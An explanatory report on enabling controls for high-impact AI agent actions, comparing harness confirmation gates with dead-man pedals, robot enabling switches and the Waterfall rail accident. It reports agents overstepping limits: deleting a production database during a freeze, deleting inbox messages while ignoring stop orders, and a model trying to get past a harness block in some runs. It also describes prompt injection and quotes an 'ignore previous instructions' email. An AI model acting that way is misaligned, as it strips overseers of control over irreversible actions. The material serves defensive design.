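# Human-held enabling controls for high-impact actions by AI agents

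## Agents, high-impact actions and the controls that permit them

An enabling control permits a machine to act but does not by itself start it. On a petrol lawn mower, for example, the user starts the engine by pulling a cord, but the engine runs only while the user squeezes the bar on the handle. Such controls come from machinery, where an operator might faint, fall or walk away. They matter for artificial intelligence because some AI systems now delete files, pay invoices and operate locks, and the people responsible for those systems need a way to decide which of these actions happen.

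### What an agent is and how it acts

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a web browser, a shell (a text window for typing commands to a computer), a payment service or a door lock. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, says that an agent differs from a chatbot because the model directs its own process instead of following a fixed script. It plans a step, takes it, reads the result, adjusts and repeats. The paper gives the example of an employee who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and files the expense. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may pause and ask whether to look up the policy.

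Inside an agent, one piece of software chooses and another acts. The model, a large language model, takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that executes, delays or refuses its tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the traffic between them:

1. The developer's application sends the model the user's request, along with a list of the available tools and the form of input that each accepts.
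2. The model responds with a structured message, which holds the name of a tool and a set of arguments (for a payment tool, say, an amount and an account number).
3. The application reads the message and runs the operation.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, together with the conversation so far.
5. The cycle repeats until the model's response contains no further tool call.

The model never runs anything itself. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a proposal from an executed action. Between steps 2 and 3, nothing has yet happened in the world, and the harness determines how long that interval lasts. It can be close to zero, as with Anthropic's tool runner for developers, which executes tools automatically when Claude calls them unless someone adds a check.

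A control has to act between the agent's proposal of an action and its execution. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) assigns one layer of the harness to decide when a proposed action may become an external one. An incident from February 2026 shows the weakness of putting the rule in the model's instructions instead. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had told an agent named OpenClaw to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) reports that she then watched it rapidly delete messages from her inbox. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, and evidently nothing outside the model made the deletions wait for her answer. A check in the harness can withhold the call whatever text the model produces.

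The model's training still matters. Liu considers both a well-trained model and a strict harness necessary, because a well-trained model in a permissive harness can still carry out harmful calls, and a poor model in a strict harness still produces poor work. A harness with a permission layer does not guarantee safety either. In *Agentao*, Jin (2026) describes a harness designed to separate model proposals from authorised execution, but disclaims any formal safety guarantee.

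The check must also be in the software that executes the call. For some tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and usually notifies the developer's application only after the call has finished, so a check in that application would come too late. If an agent can also reach the payment service through its shell, a check on the payment tool alone doesn't block that route.

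### High-impact actions

High-impact actions, meaning actions whose harm would be large and hard to reverse, need a control of this kind. Most tool calls do not, because an agent that had to wait for a person each time it read a file would be of little use.

Official guidance uses different words for much the same group of actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterparts from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, asks for human approval "where the cost of error is high", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Its examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* says the document calls for oversight of "high-impact or irreversible actions", while a July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate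 (2026) refers to "high-impact or sensitive" ones. These phrases cover overlapping but not identical sets of actions. An email to a colleague is irreversible but usually harmless, and emptying a huge folder does little damage if the folder has a working undo. Judging an action therefore requires considering its size and reversibility together with its reach, meaning the number of people and systems it affects.

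Deleting a production database, the live store of records a business runs on, is a high-impact action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The founder learned of it only after the deletion was complete. The harm from such a deletion depends on how much the business relies on the data, and whether it can be reversed depends on whether a recent backup exists. It affects every customer with a record in the database.

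By contrast, the harm from sending money has an exact figure, and a single transfer has a narrow reach. But reversing it may depend on the recipient's cooperation, and an agent can repeat the transfer many times before anyone looks at the account. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments without setting off an alert.

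For a physical action, reversibility has to refer to the effect rather than the command. An agent that unlocks a door can lock it again a second later, but it cannot undo the entry of anyone who walked through in between. The size of the harm depends on who was outside, which the tool call does not record, and the harm can affect everyone in the building.

High-impact actions are harder to recognise from the call itself than these examples suggest. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, observe that a single mouse click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation, while one shell command can compress many steps into a single call. A harness that receives only the coordinates of a click cannot distinguish a "Cancel" button from a "Delete" button. The control's designer has to either give the harness enough information to identify the action or put the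 check further along, in the payment service or the lock.

### Trigger, permission and stop

When a person taps "Pay" in a banking app, the tap both starts the payment and permits it. With an agent, the trigger and the permission are separate. The trigger is the event that makes the agent propose an action, such as a user typing a request, an invoice arriving or a clock reaching midnight. The permission is the condition that the harness requires before it carries out the proposal, such as a setting, a person's approval or a key that someone is holding down. The stop is whatever ends an action already under way or prevents the rest of it.

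Everyday speech blurs these distinctions. Someone who tells an agent to "clear out my old mail" has supplied a trigger, but the request alone does not settle whether the agent may delete ten thousand messages without showing her a list. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) frames this in terms of delegated authority, where the agent should work out helpful steps but should not invent new authority for itself. "Switch it off" is also ambiguous, since it can mean halting the current action or withdrawing permission for future ones.

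On the lawn mower, pulling the cord is the trigger, squeezing the bar is the permission, and letting go of the bar is the stop. A held control therefore combines permission and stop in one input, separate from the trigger.

A stop button by itself works quite differently, and its weakness is one of timing. Suppose an action begins at time zero and does irreversible harm after *T* seconds. The button helps only if

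*time to notice + time to reach the button + time for the button to take effect < T*

Yue's case went wrong on the middle term. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. If an agent deletes five messages a second (an invented rate, for illustration) and its owner needs forty seconds to notice and get there, the agent will have deleted two hundred messages by then. Krebs on Security (2026) adds that she had been sending the agent instant messages ordering it to stop. Such orders go to the model, and Liu warns that an agent may acknowledge "stop" while its actions continue. For a bank transfer made in one call, *T* may be shorter than any human reaction time, in which case a stop button would not help even if it worked perfectly and was within reach.

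With an enabling control, the harness does not act until the person's input arrives, so a person who is asleep, distracted or out of signal delays a deletion rather than allowing it. Engineers say that such a control fails towards inaction. They can also wire an emergency stop so that a broken cable halts the machine, but the machine will still keep running if the operator is absent.

Inaction can also cause harm. A door that stays locked during a fire is dangerous, and stopping an agent halfway through converting a database to a new format may do more damage than letting it finish. Before relying on an enabling control, a designer has to identify the safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does the least harm.

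### Four kinds of control

The controls that people use over agents differ mostly in when the person acts and in what silence means.

| Control | What the person does | When | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Presses it to halt the agent | After the action has begun | The action runs to its end |
| Standing permission | Allows a type of action in the settings | Once, perhaps months earlier | Every later action of that type goes through |
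| Confirmation gate | Approves or refuses one proposed action | After the proposal, before execution | The action does not happen |
| Hold-to-run | Keeps an input pressed | Before the action and throughout it | The action does not start; on release, it stops |

The last column divides the controls in the table into two groups by what happens when the human does nothing. The action proceeds if a stop button or a standing permission is already in place, but a confirmation gate or a hold-to-run control blocks it.

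Many products offer both standing permissions and confirmation gates. In Anthropic's applications, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Standing permissions are more convenient, but they become riskier over time. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns of stale "allow" decisions. If a system checks permissions only at start-up and not at each call, an attacker who gets in later can use an approval that nobody would give again.

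A confirmation gate ties permission to one particular action, but it interrupts someone each time. As the interruptions accumulate, people scrutinise them less, a decline known as approval fatigue. Once the person approves, the harness executes the call, and only a stop button can help if they change their mind. Hold-to-run lets the person withdraw permission at any point during the action by releasing the control. This is most useful for actions that take some time, such as a long run of deletions or the movement of a motorised gate. A transfer made in a single call cannot be interrupted, although the harness can still refuse to send it unless someone is holding the control.

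### Sensed context and prompt injection

An agent's action can be triggered by sensed context instead of a user's request. Sensed context is what an agent learns from cameras, microphones, location, instruments or incoming data without its user telling it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance defines triggers as conditions on which to act and treats them as an ordinary part of designing an agent. Guo and colleagues count event streams and screenshots among the inputs that a harness prepares for the model. For example, a warehouse agent might receive a camera image of a van at the loading bay at six in the morning and propose to unlock the gate. Unlike a typed command, the image doesn't guarantee that anybody was paying attention when the agent received it. There may be nobody near the stop button, so any control that depends on a person's input must first reach someone who can give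 it.

Attackers can also plant text or other content where an agent will read it, so that the agent takes it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Anthropic's example is an email in a user's inbox that contains instructions to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger's address. The user asked only for a search of the inbox, but the model receives both the request and the email as text, and a vulnerable model may comply with the email. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks but says that its safeguards are no guarantee. When an attack succeeds, the attacker has captured the trigger, in the terms used above. A permission that the harness enforces can still block the action, so long as nothing the model does can supply that permission. This condition is easy to break. If the "Approve" button appears on the same screen that the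 agent operates, the agent can click it, and if the model writes the description that a person reads before approving, the attacker may influence that description too.

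## Dead-man controls and enabling switches in machinery

Most designs for held controls on machines correct a weakness in an earlier design. The failures of these controls matter as much as their designs to anyone who wants an AI agent to take dangerous actions only while a person holds a control.

### Spring-loaded handles and the mower bar

A dead-man's switch is a handle or pedal that a spring pushes to "off" unless somebody holds it, so it switches off if the operator faints. Railways adopted it for electric trams and underground trains. A steam locomotive carried a fireman who could stop the train if the driver fell ill, but the driver of an electric train was often alone. The Australian track operator ARTC defines a deadman device as one that reacts to an interruption in the driver's continuous input. On a train, the device cuts the power and applies the brakes, because a stationary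 train is the safe state.

The lawn mower's bar works on the same principle. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers* (1979) requires such a control on mowers made after June 1982. The blade must stop completely within 3.0 seconds of the control's release. Testers time the stop from maximum speed, after the mower has run at that speed for at least six minutes. Counsel Stack's *Walk-behind rotary power mower controls* gives the same wording in the 2026 code.

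Those three seconds are a release delay, the time after the user lets go during which the machine can still do harm. A spinning blade can cut off a finger well within that time. The limit presumably works because the user lets go at the far end of the handle and needs a moment to reach the blade.

The standard also requires the user to perform a second, distinct action, in addition to squeezing the bar, to restart the blade once it has stopped. Someone who grabs the handle to drag the mower off a flower bed therefore doesn't start the blade by accident.

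The Commission estimated that blades injured about 77,000 people a year, including about 7,300 finger amputations and 2,600 toe amputations. It expected the standard to prevent or lessen about 60,000 of these injuries. That forecast is based on 1977 data and covers the whole standard, which also requires foot shields, so it does not measure the effect of the bar alone.

Makers can meet the rule by stopping either the blade alone or the blade and engine together, as NASD's *Think Safety With ... Walk-Behind Rotary Lawnmowers* describes. The original rule required the first design for engines with only a manual starter. In 1981 Congress had the Commission allow the second as well, if the starter is near the top of the handle or a shield surrounds the whole mower. The second design makes users restart the engine after every release, which gives them a small but regular reason to tie the bar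 down.

### Two-hand control

An operator who feeds metal into a press is in danger even when fully conscious, because a free hand can reach into the closing tool. Two-hand control requires the operator to press two buttons at once, one with each hand. If the buttons are far enough from the tool, pressing them keeps both hands out of danger while the press closes. The input then shows where the operator's hands are as well as whether somebody is pressing.

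ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2019), the current international standard for two-hand controls, excludes enabling devices and hold-to-run devices from its scope. Typically, the same two-hand control both permits and starts the dangerous movement.

The older European standard, as published by Belgium's standards body NBN (2008), has separate clauses on ending the output signal, preventing defeat of the control, and pressing the two buttons synchronously. Requiring synchronous pressing makes cheating harder, because if an operator tapes one button down to free a hand, the two signals don't arrive together and the press doesn't start.

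The guarding company Axelent points out that the operator may start a movement that endangers somebody else, and so needs a clear view of the hazard zone. However the buttons are arranged, a colleague's hand can be in the press while both of the operator's hands are safely on the buttons.

### Sifa and the periodic release

If a handle or pedal only has to stay down, a heavy object can hold it there. To detect this, railways in Germany and some neighbouring countries use a system called Sifa, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung* ("safety driving circuit"). In its common form, the driver holds down a pedal or button and must briefly release it about every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't release it in time, a light comes on, then a warning sounds for a few seconds, and then the train brakes to a stop. Another version measures distance travelled as well as time.

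The periodic release shows that the driver can still respond, since a bag on the pedal could not do it. If the driver collapses and their foot slips off, the system reacts in the usual way. If their body keeps the pedal down, the system cannot detect the collapse until the current interval ends, up to 30 seconds later, or 15 seconds later on average if the collapse is equally likely at any point. A train at 100 km/h covers over 800 metres in 30 seconds, and the warnings add further delay.

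Drivers can also easily learn a regular rhythm. After serious accidents in which drivers kept working the pedal while asleep, the East German railway introduced Sifa86, a version that required drivers to acknowledge a light that came on at random times and distances. Mok, writing about British railways, argues that periodic acknowledgement easily becomes routine and detects neither distraction nor microsleep, a lapse into sleep lasting a few seconds. Mok attributes a fatal accident at Croydon to a driver's microsleep. Car makers face a similar problem when they monitor drivers while a computer steers.

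### The three-position switch

Industrial robots normally work behind a fence, but someone has to go inside to program their movements. The programmer carries a hand-held control unit called a teach pendant and may stand within reach of the arm. *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, an older manual chapter from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during programming, adjustment and maintenance rather than normal production.

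A simple two-position dead-man's button on the pendant would protect a programmer who fainted, but it would be less protective if the programmer were frightened. Someone who sees the arm lurch towards them may drop the pendant or clench it, and *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a guide by the switch manufacturer IDEC, explains that nobody can predict which. If they clench a two-position switch, the robot keeps moving.

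A three-position enabling switch lets the robot move only while the hand holds it at a middle point, and stops the robot if the hand releases it or squeezes it fully. *Industrial robots* (2015), a German guide to the international robot standard ISO 10218 from the accident insurers' association DGUV, calls the fully squeezed state the "panic position".

| What the hand does | Switch position | Both contacts | Movement |
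|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 1 | Open | Blocked |
| Presses to the middle | 2 | Closed | Permitted |
| Squeezes hard | 3 | Open | Stopped |
| Relaxes from 3 towards the middle | 2, on the way back | Remain open | Still blocked |
| Lets go, then presses to the middle again | 1, then 2 | Open, then closed | Permitted again |

The fourth row matters because a clenched hand passes back through the middle position as it relaxes. If the contacts closed again there, the robot would be allowed to move just as the frightened person began to recover. The maker's manual *Operation of enabling switches* reproduces the rule from IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which ends the enabling function on the return from position 3 to position 2. Banner Engineering's *Safety Enabling Device* describes a switch with two pairs of terminals, neither of which re-closes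 after a full squeeze. The programmer has to let go completely and press again before resuming work.

According to DGUV, only three-position switches are acceptable on robots built since the standard took effect in February 2007. Two-position switches remain on older machines and are sometimes more comfortable over a long session, because the user doesn't have to keep finding the middle position. The Robot Report notes that a revised ISO 10218 came out in 2025, so DGUV's guide reflects the earlier edition.

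The robot also takes time to stop after the programmer releases the switch. DGUV divides this stopping time into reaction time, while signals travel and relays switch, and braking time. In the ordinary teaching mode, the robot may move at no more than 250 millimetres a second, which partly compensates for the delay by limiting how far it travels before stopping. A hypothetical robot that took half a second to stop would travel at most 12.5 centimetres after the programmer let go.

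### Permission without a start

Like the mower's bar, the switch must not start anything by itself. Under IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2020), the international standard for three-position switches, activating the switch allows a separate start control to begin operation, while deactivating it triggers a stop and prevents any new operation from starting.

The programmer holds the enabling switch and presses a second key to drive the robot's arm in some direction. Robot engineers call that second key a hold-to-run control too, although here it commands the movement while the enabling switch permits it. The arm should move only while the programmer holds both. Holding the switch doesn't specify a direction or distance, so the machine needs a separate command for those.

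DGUV identifies a gap in this arrangement. The enabling switch's signal must go through circuits with special safety requirements, but the command key's signal need not. If a fault leaves the command permanently on, pressing the enabling switch to its middle position starts the robot. DGUV wants employers to mention this in training. Permission and start are therefore separate only when no command is already waiting. An AI agent may have a proposed action waiting in its harness when a person grips the control, so gripping it can release an action the person did not know was there.

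DGUV describes a test mode in which a programmer can run the robot at up to full speed after separately selecting high speed. If nobody activates the enabling switch for more than five minutes, that selection expires and the programmer has to make it again. DGUV also calls for additional protection, such as more enabling switches, where several people have to be in the danger zone. With a switch each, they can all stop the robot, including anyone the programmer cannot see.

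### Two contacts that check each other

An electrical contact can stick or weld shut, and to the controller a welded contact looks exactly like a held switch. Designers therefore put two contacts in the switch and allow movement only when both are closed:

*movement permitted = contact A closed **and** contact B closed*

If contact A welds shut, contact B still opens when the programmer lets go, and the robot stops. But the switch would still seem to work normally, so nobody would know that only one contact was protecting the programmer. If B later welded shut too, letting go would not stop the robot. Redundancy therefore needs fault detection. After each release, the controller compares the two contacts and registers a fault if one is open while the other stays closed.

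The two contacts in a hand-operated switch never change at exactly the same moment, so a check that compares them needs some time tolerance. Universal Robots' *Three Position Enabling Device* gives a tolerance of one second. A shorter tolerance detects faults sooner but produces more false alarms when someone presses slowly.

According to DGUV, the robot standard requires that no single fault disable the protection and that the system detect at least some faults. This usually means two complete channels from the switch to the part that cuts the power, with two processors comparing their data. The required reliability is level d on a scale from a to e. IDEC says the level is this demanding because people use enabling switches where the door interlocks are off. The switch takes over the protection that the locked door normally provides.

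However, the same pressure operates both contacts, so if something other than a conscious person holds the switch in its middle position, their signals still match and the controller detects no fault.

### The Waterfall accident

On 31 January 2003 a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla left Waterfall station, accelerated under full power and overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h. The driver and six passengers died. A Special Commission of Inquiry found that the driver had had a sudden cardiac arrest. NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident* records the commission's finding that the static weight of the driver's legs kept the deadman pedal in the set position after he collapsed.

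The pedal was more carefully designed than a simple spring. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, published alongside the Commission's report, the driver had to keep the pedal in a central position, and too little or too much pressure triggered the emergency brakes. Investigators tested the wrecked train's deadman components and found that they worked correctly, so a second contact to guard against a stuck first one would have made no difference.

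The pedal took much more force to set than to keep set, which explains what happened. On this train and five others, investigators needed between 83.8 and 95.6 newtons to set the pedal, roughly the weight of 9 kilograms. It then stayed set until the force fell to between 39.4 and 54.4 newtons, the weight of about 4 to 5.5 kilograms. A driver had to press down deliberately at first, but afterwards the weight of a resting leg could be enough. The engineering drawings specified no minimum release force.

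An instructor at the State Rail Authority, the train's operator, had reported this in November 1988, the year the trains entered service. He found that the weight of his legs held the pedal down when his feet were at the front of the plate. The manufacturer at first could not reproduce the effect. In March 1991 it conceded that this was theoretically possible, but only for a driver weighing more than 115 kilograms. The driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kilograms. In the years between, the operator changed the direction in which the hand control twisted, for occupational health reasons, but investigators found no evidence that it had improved the system's safety function.

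To test the explanation, investigators recruited three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight and had them act out incapacitation in a simulator. When a person over 110 kilograms had both feet forward, the weight of their legs alone held the pedal down. A volunteer of the driver's build could also hold it down with one foot and crossed legs, or with knees or feet wedged against the cab's fittings. The team repeated some of these scenarios in the unused cab of a moving train and got the same result. Three volunteers are too few to show how often a collapse would keep the pedal down, but the tests showed that it could happen without an unusual posture.

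The pedal detected pressure, which the operator treated as proof that a conscious driver was at the controls. Some of the operator's other safeguards, including its medical procedures, relied on the assumption that the deadman system was infallible. Nobody had designed the system to detect whether the driver was watching the line. Pressure, presence and attention usually occur together, so one is easy to mistake for another, but a driver can lose consciousness in a cardiac arrest and still press the pedal with the same force.

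The way the train combined its inputs made this worse. The driver could use the foot pedal or a twist-grip handle, and either was sufficient:

*driver assumed in control = pedal in the middle **or** handle twisted*

When either of two inputs is enough to keep a system enabled, a false signal from one defeats it regardless of the other. Requiring both inputs makes a false permission less likely, but here the second input added another way for the system to fail. The choice of hand or foot control let drivers rest one or the other on a long run. In the simulator, an incapacitated driver could also keep the handle twisted, although the investigators could not repeat this reliably.

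A system like Sifa would probably have helped. Australian railways call such systems vigilance controls, and other trains already used them. A study for the Special Commission modelled how one would have affected the accident and found that the emergency brakes would have brought the train below its overturning speed in time. About 68 seconds passed between the driver's last probable action and the signal near the end of the run. Only the more modern controls, which take account of the driver's other actions and the train's speed, could complete their full cycle of waiting, warning and braking in under 60 seconds. The Ministry did not regard vigilance control as a complete replacement for a deadman pedal, because on another stretch of track a train might reach a dangerous speed sooner. A pedal can respond as soon as pressure is released, while a vigilance control can detect an incapacitated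 driver whose weight still holds the pedal down.

The train also carried a guard who could apply the emergency brake. But guards had not been trained to recognise a speeding train, and some junior guards were reluctant to challenge a driver. A second person gives little protection if they lack both the knowledge and the standing to intervene.

### Controls that operators tie down

The Waterfall investigators also found evidence that some drivers had deliberately defeated the pedal. Drivers told them that some colleagues wedged the stick of a red signal flag between the desk and the pedal to hold the pedal in the middle position. The rear cab of the wrecked train had wear marks consistent with a flagstick, and the investigators found similar marks in all 29 cars they randomly sampled from the same type of train. In eight of those cars, somebody had put a gum-like substance in the upper part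 of the foot well, apparently to give the stick a better grip.

If the sample was truly random, finding such marks on all 29 cars suggests that at least nine in ten cars in the fleet had them. This rate applies to cars, not to drivers or journeys. One driver with a flagstick could mark many cars over the years, and some marks may have come from maintenance staff who propped the pedal down for their own work. The evidence that people defeated the hand control with elastic bands and heavy bags came from witnesses and anecdotes.

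A train driver who wedges down the dead-man's pedal may be wide awake and watching every signal. The wedge does no harm while the driver stays alert, but it prevents the system from reacting if the driver collapses. A hundred safe journeys can therefore make it seem harmless. Some boat owners do much the same with a kill cord, which should connect the helmsman to the engine's cut-out. They tie it to the boat for convenience, so the engine keeps running if they fall overboard.

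Discomfort may be one reason for tying down the train's controls. Drivers had complained of injuries similar to repetitive strain from using the deadman system. A heavier spring might better resist the weight of a resting leg, but it would also hurt more to hold, giving drivers more reason to use a flagstick instead. Solicitors for the train's manufacturer submitted that nobody can design a deadman pedal without limitations. That position suited their client, but this trade-off gives it some support.

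From 2005 to 2012, DGUV recorded between 138 and 377 notifiable accidents a year (those that kept someone off work for more than three days) on German robot systems and similar automatic machines. Accidents trended downward even though the number of installed robot systems rose from 126,000 to 161,988. The totals combine bypassed safeguards with falls and component failures, so they cannot show how many people enabling switches saved or how many were hurt because someone had bypassed one.

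The surrounding system can give people a reason to defeat a control. A teach pendant carries an emergency-stop button whose circuit must stay closed, so unplugging the pendant to use it elsewhere would halt the whole production line. Installers therefore add a button that bypasses the circuit during the change. DGUV warns that this button may stick, or that workers may lock it down for convenience. It recommends a timer that gives the worker a few minutes to plug something back in and then ends the bypass, even if the button is still down.

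## Confirmation gates that approve one action at a time

Most AI agents give their users a confirmation gate rather than a pedal or switch to hold down. Making the agent pause for an answer is easy, but it is harder to show the person what the action will actually do and to ensure that the harness then carries out that exact action.

### One payment, from proposal to record

Suppose a small firm's bookkeeping agent reads an invoice and proposes to pay a supplier €4,800. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes software that sits between such a proposal and the payment service.

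The software first rewrites the proposal in a standard form. A model may phrase the same action differently each time, so a rule that looked only for the word "pay" would miss "transfer" or "settle". In Fatmi's example, an agent releasing software might write "Deploy the payments service to production", or send a structured call with the verb "deploy" or "release". The software turns all three into the same record, with fields for the person the agent acts for, the target system, the operation, the object, the parameters, the context and the "blast radius", meaning how much the action could affect. The record leaves out the agent's reasons for the action.

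The software computes a hash of this record, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. If the amount changes from €4,800 to €48,000, the hash changes too. Deciding which differences to ignore takes some care. In one of Fatmi's examples, an email whose text ends in a stray space gets the same hash as one without it. Ignoring the space is harmless in an email, but in a shell command a space can change which folder the computer deletes.

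Next comes classification. The software evaluates the action against the firm's policies and the current state of the system:

*decision = Eval(action, policies, state)*

Each proposed action has three possible outcomes. PERMIT lets it run immediately, DENY blocks it, and DEFER suspends it until, for example, a person approves it, a new policy takes effect or a time limit expires. A policy may depend only on the action, as with a list of forbidden operations, or on the state, as with a daily limit on the agent's spending. If the software crashes or cannot find a policy, the action does not run.

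The firm's policy defers any transfer above €1,000, so the harness stores the payment with its hash and waits. Because the payment is stored, nobody has to query the model again to find out what action it proposed. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services, describes one way to build the wait. The workflow issues a token and pauses while a separate approval application shows the request to a reviewer, then returns the token with the answer. If nobody answers within a set time, the workflow can send the request to a second reviewer or default to a safe outcome, typically blocking the action.

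AWS recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, its possible consequences, and the agent's reasoning and data sources, and warns that showing the action alone makes review a formality. Text planted in the invoice may have influenced the agent's reasoning, so the screen should show the amount and account number from the stored record, not from the model's summary.

When the reviewer approves the payment in Fatmi's design, the approval becomes part of the state, and the software evaluates the action again before any money is sent. Since the state has changed, the result can now be PERMIT.

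Without this second evaluation, a click would send the payment directly, creating a route to execution that doesn't check the policies. That check matters when circumstances change during the wait. Suppose the firm also limits the agent to €10,000 a day, and the agent pays other suppliers €7,000 that day before the reviewer approves. The new payment would bring the total to €11,800, so the second evaluation returns DENY despite the approval. Fatmi also wants the same action, policies and state always to produce the same decision, so that an investigator can later reproduce it. Treating the approval as part of the state makes this possible.

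After a PERMIT, the software issues a signed permit that expires and is valid only for this hash. The payment service must reject any request without one. The software also marks the hash as used, so the agent can't repeat the transfer unless a policy allows repeats. Two legitimate payments of the same amount to the same supplier would have the same hash, so the firm would need to include something like the invoice number in the record.

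Finally, the software logs the decision with the hash, the policy version, a fingerprint of the state and the time. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so later tampering can be detected. AWS adds the reviewer's identity and the times of the notification and the response.

Fatmi tested a prototype on a single workstation. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, so nearly all the delay at a gate comes from the person. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, and a million duplicate requests produced no double execution. Fatmi ran these tests and chose the attacks. Fatmi also reports that "coverage" in normal operation was 0.9993, where 1 would mean that nothing ran without a valid permit. Taken literally, this means that about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without one, which fits poorly with the other results. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults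 and malformed requests in the test.

### Who decides that an action needs a gate

In the payment example, a written rule determined that the transfer needed approval. AWS recommends this approach. Its baseline lets an agent read without approval, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and sets stricter conditions for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. The rules can also depend on a request's frequency, time of day and origin. AWS advises against leaving the risk classification to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because an attacker could plant text that gets a dangerous request marked as low-risk. A model's classification may be used as an input, but fixed rules should check it.

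People can read such rules and test them before anything goes wrong, but the rules are blunt. Five transfers of €950 would each fall below the firm's €1,000 threshold, and only the daily limit would eventually stop them.

The alternative is to train the model to recognise when an action needs confirmation. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that could operate a web browser, to request confirmation before completing a purchase, sending an email or otherwise changing the state of the world. A model can recognise from the page that a click will complete a purchase, which a harness often cannot. But if the model doesn't request confirmation, the person has no chance to refuse the action.

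OpenAI measures how often the model asks when it should:

*confirmation recall = relevant actions before which the agent asked ÷ all relevant actions*

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reports an overall recall of 91.0%, which at face value means the agent would carry out nine of every hundred relevant actions without asking for confirmation. OpenAI considers this figure an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures, but it does not give a corrected one. Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, scored 90.8% or 92.1% depending on the model behind it. The new agent's recall was higher in three critical categories, at 100.0% for editing permissions, 99.9% for high-stakes communications and 100.0% for financial transactions.

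Recall doesn't penalise unnecessary requests, so an agent that asked before every mouse movement would score 100% despite being too tedious to use. In its tests of GPT-5.4, a later model, OpenAI tracked "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" separately, as a form of deceptive behaviour. Recall also doesn't measure whether the agent described the action correctly or whether the person understood the request before answering.

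The figures have changed little since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives scores of 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communications and 0.94 for confirmations in general. GPT-5.4 had scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94. The test may have changed since 2025, so the rise from 91% to 94% may not be an improvement.

By this time OpenAI was putting the confirmation policy in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. This lets the company change the policy quickly and other developers adapt it. The policy therefore reaches the model as text, like Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, although OpenAI has trained its models to follow it.

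OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more informative test, which measures what happens when the agent makes mistakes. It compares models with and without the confirmation policy in simulated workplaces. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions, easily confused files and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. The table gives the percentage of harmful outcomes for Astra, released in September, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

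| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped Sol much more than Astra, which already made fewer mistakes without it. Even with the policy, Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3%. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke errors, so the rate in everyday use should be lower. Still, a firm that relied on the model alone would have no control when the model failed to ask.

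A check in the harness has different weaknesses. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a feature called Auto-review has a second model evaluate certain commands, and the harness blocks those it judges unsafe. When OpenAI tested how the agent responds to a block, Sol at the highest reasoning setting tried to get around it in 5% of runs. Usually it retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps in a poorly configured setup. Astra made no such attempts. The reviewer in Auto-review is a model, but an agent could exploit the same kind of gap to bypass a person's approval. A rule in the harness should gate high-impact actions, and the model can ask about actions that nobody thought to write a rule for.

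### What an approval must be bound to

An approval protects people only if the action the agent executes is the one they saw. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) reports that in harnesses for coding agents, the executed action can be broader or later than the one the person approved, or different in scope. To prevent this, the harness has to bind each approval to five things.

| The approval is bound to | What could happen otherwise |
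|---|---|
| The exact action | Permission to read a folder also covers deleting it |
| Its parameters | €4,800 becomes €48,000 |
| Its destination | The right amount goes to the wrong account |
| Its time | The agent uses Monday's approval on Friday, after the supplier has cancelled the invoice |
| The approver | Someone without authority approves the payment |

The harness should execute the action only when all five conditions hold:

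*execute = the action, parameters and destination match what the person saw **and** the approval is still valid and unused **and** the approver had the authority to give it*

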